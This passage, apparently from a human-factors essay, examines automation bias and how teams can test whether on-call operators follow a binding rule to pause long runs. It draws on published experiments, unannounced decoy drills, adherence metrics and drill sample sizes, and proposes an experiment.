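Altogether, 9 of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one. If earlier failures made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers had expected more errors after a longer run of good advice, but found no significant effect.

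After an early failure, the students' ratings of their trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking 97% of the readings they needed. Students who had never seen the aid fail checked 92%. A team that asks its operators how much they trust the monitor will learn little about whether they open the log.

These effects lasted through a two-hour session. An operator on the fourteen-day run may see hundreds of routine reports between unclear ones. Nobody has measured how quickly the lesson fades over weeks, and Manzey and colleagues caution that experience with real systems builds up over months and years.

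*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, is more pessimistic. It concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The later experiment is compatible with that if "prevented" means eliminated, since two students followed a wrong diagnosis even after encountering an earlier one. But reducing errors from nine to two would be well worthwhile on an overnight watch.

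### Opening the log without taking it in

In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

The researchers wanted to know what such people had noticed, so in the 88-student experiment they stopped each student right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check. The other five had looked at everything, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

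Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults without the aid could take part, so the participants had the skill to check.

An operator trained only to open the raw log may therefore open it every time but sometimes not read it. Operators should practise the whole check: finding the newest completed step, copying out its number and comparing its time with the clock. The confirm-or-pause design already requires the number, so the practice would match the real task.

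### A drill at 2:30 a.m.

Operators are awake and expecting a problem during training sessions, so a team needs unannounced drills to learn what they do at other times. No published trial appears to have tested an on-call rota this way, but researchers have tested working plant operators in a partly similar way.

Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a trial with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, who had from a few months to 30 years of experience. In a realistic simulator, a refrigeration compressor failed and the operators had to isolate the plant. When they tried to close one of the valves, it stayed open but the display showed it as closed, much as a light did at Three Mile Island. Each operator worked through four versions of the scenario in a day, each with a different faulty valve and a debrief afterward.

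The researchers told the operators in advance that a valve would fail, so the trial could not show whether people look for a fault they don't expect. It does show why a drill should measure what operators do. When the simulator produced about 5 alarms instead of about 250, operators reported a much lower workload, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they found the valve. Workload ratings alone would have suggested that the operators were coping better.

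A drill coordinator can use a decoy in place of a real training run. The decoy is a small job that appears on the rota beside the real ones. Its readings come from saved logs of an old run that crashed, so an operator can pause it without losing any work.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| A week before | The coordinator draws a date and time at random, with at least a third of drills between midnight and 6 a.m. |
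| That afternoon | A colleague mentions in the team's chat that the log disk "was slow last week" |
| 2:30 a.m. | The monitor reports that the decoy's newest log entry is 40 minutes old, and the software phones the operator |
| 2:30 to 2:50 | Software records when the operator answers, opens the report and opens the raw log, and every command |
| At the pause, or at 2:50 | The coordinator phones, asks what the log showed and why the operator acted or didn't, then says it was a drill |
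| Next day | The two go through the record together |

The chat message supplies the plausible benign explanation. This explanation has to tempt the operator to waive the rule without being a valid reason to do so, and gossip about last week meets both conditions. The coordinator needs to ask only two questions at that hour, and should ask about the log before revealing that it was a drill, because people who know they have made a mistake may remember the evidence differently.

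If the software pauses unconfirmed runs automatically, the team should switch that off for the decoy until 2:50, or it won't find out whether the operator would have acted. In the debrief, the team should look for faults in the rule as well as in the operator. For example, if the operator took nine minutes to find the pause command, the team can fix that problem.

### Consent and the assumption that it is only a drill

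Waking people for a test they never agreed to would be unfair and would probably make them hostile to the rule. The team can ask for consent when someone joins the rota, explaining that drills happen, roughly how often, what the software records and who will see it. It should also promise not to use the results for pay or discipline, and let people exclude particular nights without giving a reason. The team can still keep the dates secret. The Berlin researchers similarly kept students from anticipating the end of a session by telling them all to expect five half-hour blocks, although some sessions ended after one.

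Asking operators to consent to drills tells them that drills exist, which may make them more careful. Drill results therefore probably overstate slightly how well operators keep to the rule. If the drills continue for as long as the rota does, however, that extra care is part of how the team actually works.

A more serious danger is that an operator mistakes a real stale log for a drill and goes back to sleep. In the earlier invented figures, one of the fortnight's 41 unclear reports comes from a faulty run, and the operator should pause whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. Adding one drill barely changes the chance that an unclear report comes from a faulty run. If operators couldn't tell drills from real reports, the team would have to add about 60 drills to the fortnight before they would be right to ignore an unclear report.

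People don't reason like this at night, and every drill adds a needless alert. The team should keep drills to a few per person per year, count them towards each person's alert load, and avoid giving them a recognisable style. The coordinator should always answer "Follow the rule" when an operator asks whether a report is a drill.

While the drill is running, a second person must watch the real runs and be able to stop the drill at once with an agreed phrase, such as "real event". The cluster's administrator should also know about the drill, in case the operator calls for help. Afterwards, the coordinator removes the old logs and checks that the monitor is reading live data. The operator then reads out the newest step number from the real run before going back to bed, because otherwise a mistaken message that "it was only a drill" could end the response to a real fault.

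### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a team needs from its drills and its real nights.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of triggers acted on | Triggers on which the operator did what the rule required in time, divided by all triggers | It looks too high if nobody counts the reports that never arrived |
| Time to action | From the trigger to evidence that the run has stopped | It looks too short if the average leaves out people who never acted |
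| Share of departures with a recorded reason | Departures with a reason that someone else can check, divided by all departures | It looks too high if "log seemed fine" counts as a reason |
| Needless stops | Pauses of runs that turned out to be healthy, per fortnight | A low figure may mean that people are ignoring the rule |

Software should search the logs for triggers afterwards, because operators can't report the ones they missed. The median time to action and the number of missed deadlines are more useful than the average time. If an operator follows the rule and the stop proves needless, it should be counted as a fault in the rule rather than an operator error.

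An overall adherence figure can be high even when an operator never follows the rule on unclear reports. Of the 2,016 reports in the fortnight, about 1,975 are routine, and the rule requires no action on them. An operator who ignores all 41 unclear reports has still followed the rule 98% of the time.

Leaving out the routine reports helps, but a single adherence rate can still mislead. Suppose the operator acts on all 27 unclear reports that arrive during waking hours and on none of the 14 that arrive at night. The operator is missing only the night reports, but the overall rate of 66% could be mistaken for carelessness at all hours, which would call for a different remedy. The team should report adherence separately for each kind of trigger and for day and night, even if some of the groups are small.

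### How many drills are enough

Suppose the team runs 30 drills with unclear reports and the operators follow the rule every time. If the true chance of a lapse on each drill is p, the chance of n drills without a lapse is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest lapse rate that the team cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Operators who fail to act 9.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 30 drills.

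| Drills, all without a lapse | Highest lapse rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Dividing three by the number of drills gives nearly the same answers for all but the smallest samples. With five people on the rota and one drill each a month, 59 drills would take about a year. Showing a rate below 1% would take about five years, and by then the team would probably have replaced the monitor and some of the people.

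The standard is also hard for a good team to pass. If operators lapse on only 2% of drills, they have about a 30% chance of getting through 59 without a lapse. With one lapse, the team would need 93 drills in total to show a lapse rate below 5%. Before it starts, the team should choose how many drills to run and how many lapses to accept, because adding drills until the result looks good is the same error as repeating a connection test until it passes.

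These calculations assume that every drill has the same chance of a lapse and that no drill affects another. Pooling results from different people and hours can break both assumptions. Suppose only 6 of the 59 drills took place at night, and that operators lapse on 30% of night drills and never by day. The team would still have a 12% chance of seeing no lapses. Even if all six night drills passed without a lapse, they could not rule out night lapse rates below 39%.

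Operators also differ in how reliably they follow the rule. In the extreme case, each person either always follows it or never does, and 59 drills with five people provide only five independent results. The team would know that these five follow the rule, but up to 45% of people in the wider pool it recruits from might not. One drill can also affect the next if colleagues compare notes afterwards and work out what the decoy looks like.

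Most teams can't run enough drills to prove that lapses are rare, but they can find common ones. A lapse that happens half the time has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five drills. It therefore makes sense to run most drills where failure seems most likely, on hedged reports in the early morning, and to report those results separately.

### Predicting a lapse from behaviour

A team might avoid some of this work if it could predict from operators' behaviour who is about to fail. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tried this with data from 87 of the 92 participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment. They used two statistical models to classify each attempt as a success or a failure, based on information such as how many alarms had gone off, how many the operator had acknowledged, how many screens they had opened and how quickly they responded.

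The better model, a Bayesian network, was right 89.5% of the time. It identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of the attempts it labelled as failures really were. How quickly the operator first switched a control to manual did not help predict failure.

Most of this accuracy could be achieved without any data on the operators' behaviour. About 72% of the attempts in the test data were successes, so always predicting "success" would have been right 72% of the time. The three scenarios also differed greatly in difficulty. Based on the success rates that the network estimated, predicting "success" for the two easier scenarios and "failure" for the hardest would be right about 82% of the time. The data on the operators' behaviour therefore added only about seven percentage points.

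The number of alarms was the most informative measure, but it is a doubtful predictor because the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario, including those caused by the operator's failure to control the plant. In the hardest scenario, failure meant reaching a high-temperature alarm, which was presumably included in the count. A model that uses this count is partly detecting failures that have already happened. To be useful during a watch, it would have to predict failure from what was known in the first few minutes.

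Amazu and colleagues tested the models on held-out parts of the same data, and most participants were students, so it is unclear how well the models would work in another control room or with experienced staff. The models also predicted whether the plant recovered, not whether the operator followed the procedure.

Even if the accuracy carried over, many of the model's warnings would be false when lapses are rare. Suppose operators lapse on 5% of triggers. Out of 1,000 triggers, the model would flag about 39 of the 50 lapses, but also about 56 of the 950 times the operator was going to act, so fewer than half of its warnings would be right. That is accurate enough to justify phoning a backup early, but not to justify cancelling the automatic pause when the model predicts that the operator will respond.

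During the overnight watch, the software can use a simpler signal that requires no prediction, and phone someone else if the operator has not opened the raw log ten minutes after the alert.

### The missing experiment

A team can use drills to learn how its own operators behave. Researchers could run an experiment to find out more generally whether a binding rule makes operators act on unclear reports, and whether it still does when they are tired.

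Researchers could recruit people who already do on-call work and have each of them watch a simulated run from home for two periods of several nights each. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would have an advisory rule: "Consider pausing if you cannot confirm the state of the run." The others would have a binding rule with the same trigger and deadline: "Pause by 2:50 unless the log shows a new step." No participant should work under both rules, because someone who has worked under the binding rule may keep treating the advisory one as binding.

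Every participant would receive both clear alarms and unclear reports, at random times among hundreds of routine reports. Each would work one period rested and one after several short nights, and half would start with the tired period. Alerts would come at the same hours in both periods so that time of day didn't affect the comparison. A wrist sensor could check how much participants had slept. The raw log would show no new step after either kind of alert, so the binding rule would always require a pause. The main measure would be whether the participant paused in time.

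Participants in the experiment need to have something at stake. They could earn a bonus for each hour of progress, lose a little of it for a needless pause, and lose much more for continuing despite a fault. Otherwise, they could pause every time without losing anything, and the experiment would not reproduce the temptation that makes the rule hard to keep.

Different results would call for different changes.

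| Result | What a team should change |
|---|---|
| Even rested people under a binding rule miss unclear reports but not clear alarms | The trigger, because people don't recognise that the rule applies |
| Adherence falls only when people are tired | The rota, or how much the software does at night |
| A binding rule helps with both kinds of report | The operator's discretion, which the team should reduce |
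| A binding rule makes no difference | The reliance on operators, because stricter wording won't help |

The experiment would be larger than most experiments on automation bias. Researchers would need about 62 people in each group, counting one unclear report per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adherence from 70% under the advisory rule to 90% under the binding one at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether the binding rule helps more with unclear reports than with clear alarms would take about four times as many people if each person saw only one kind, which is the reason to give every participant both.
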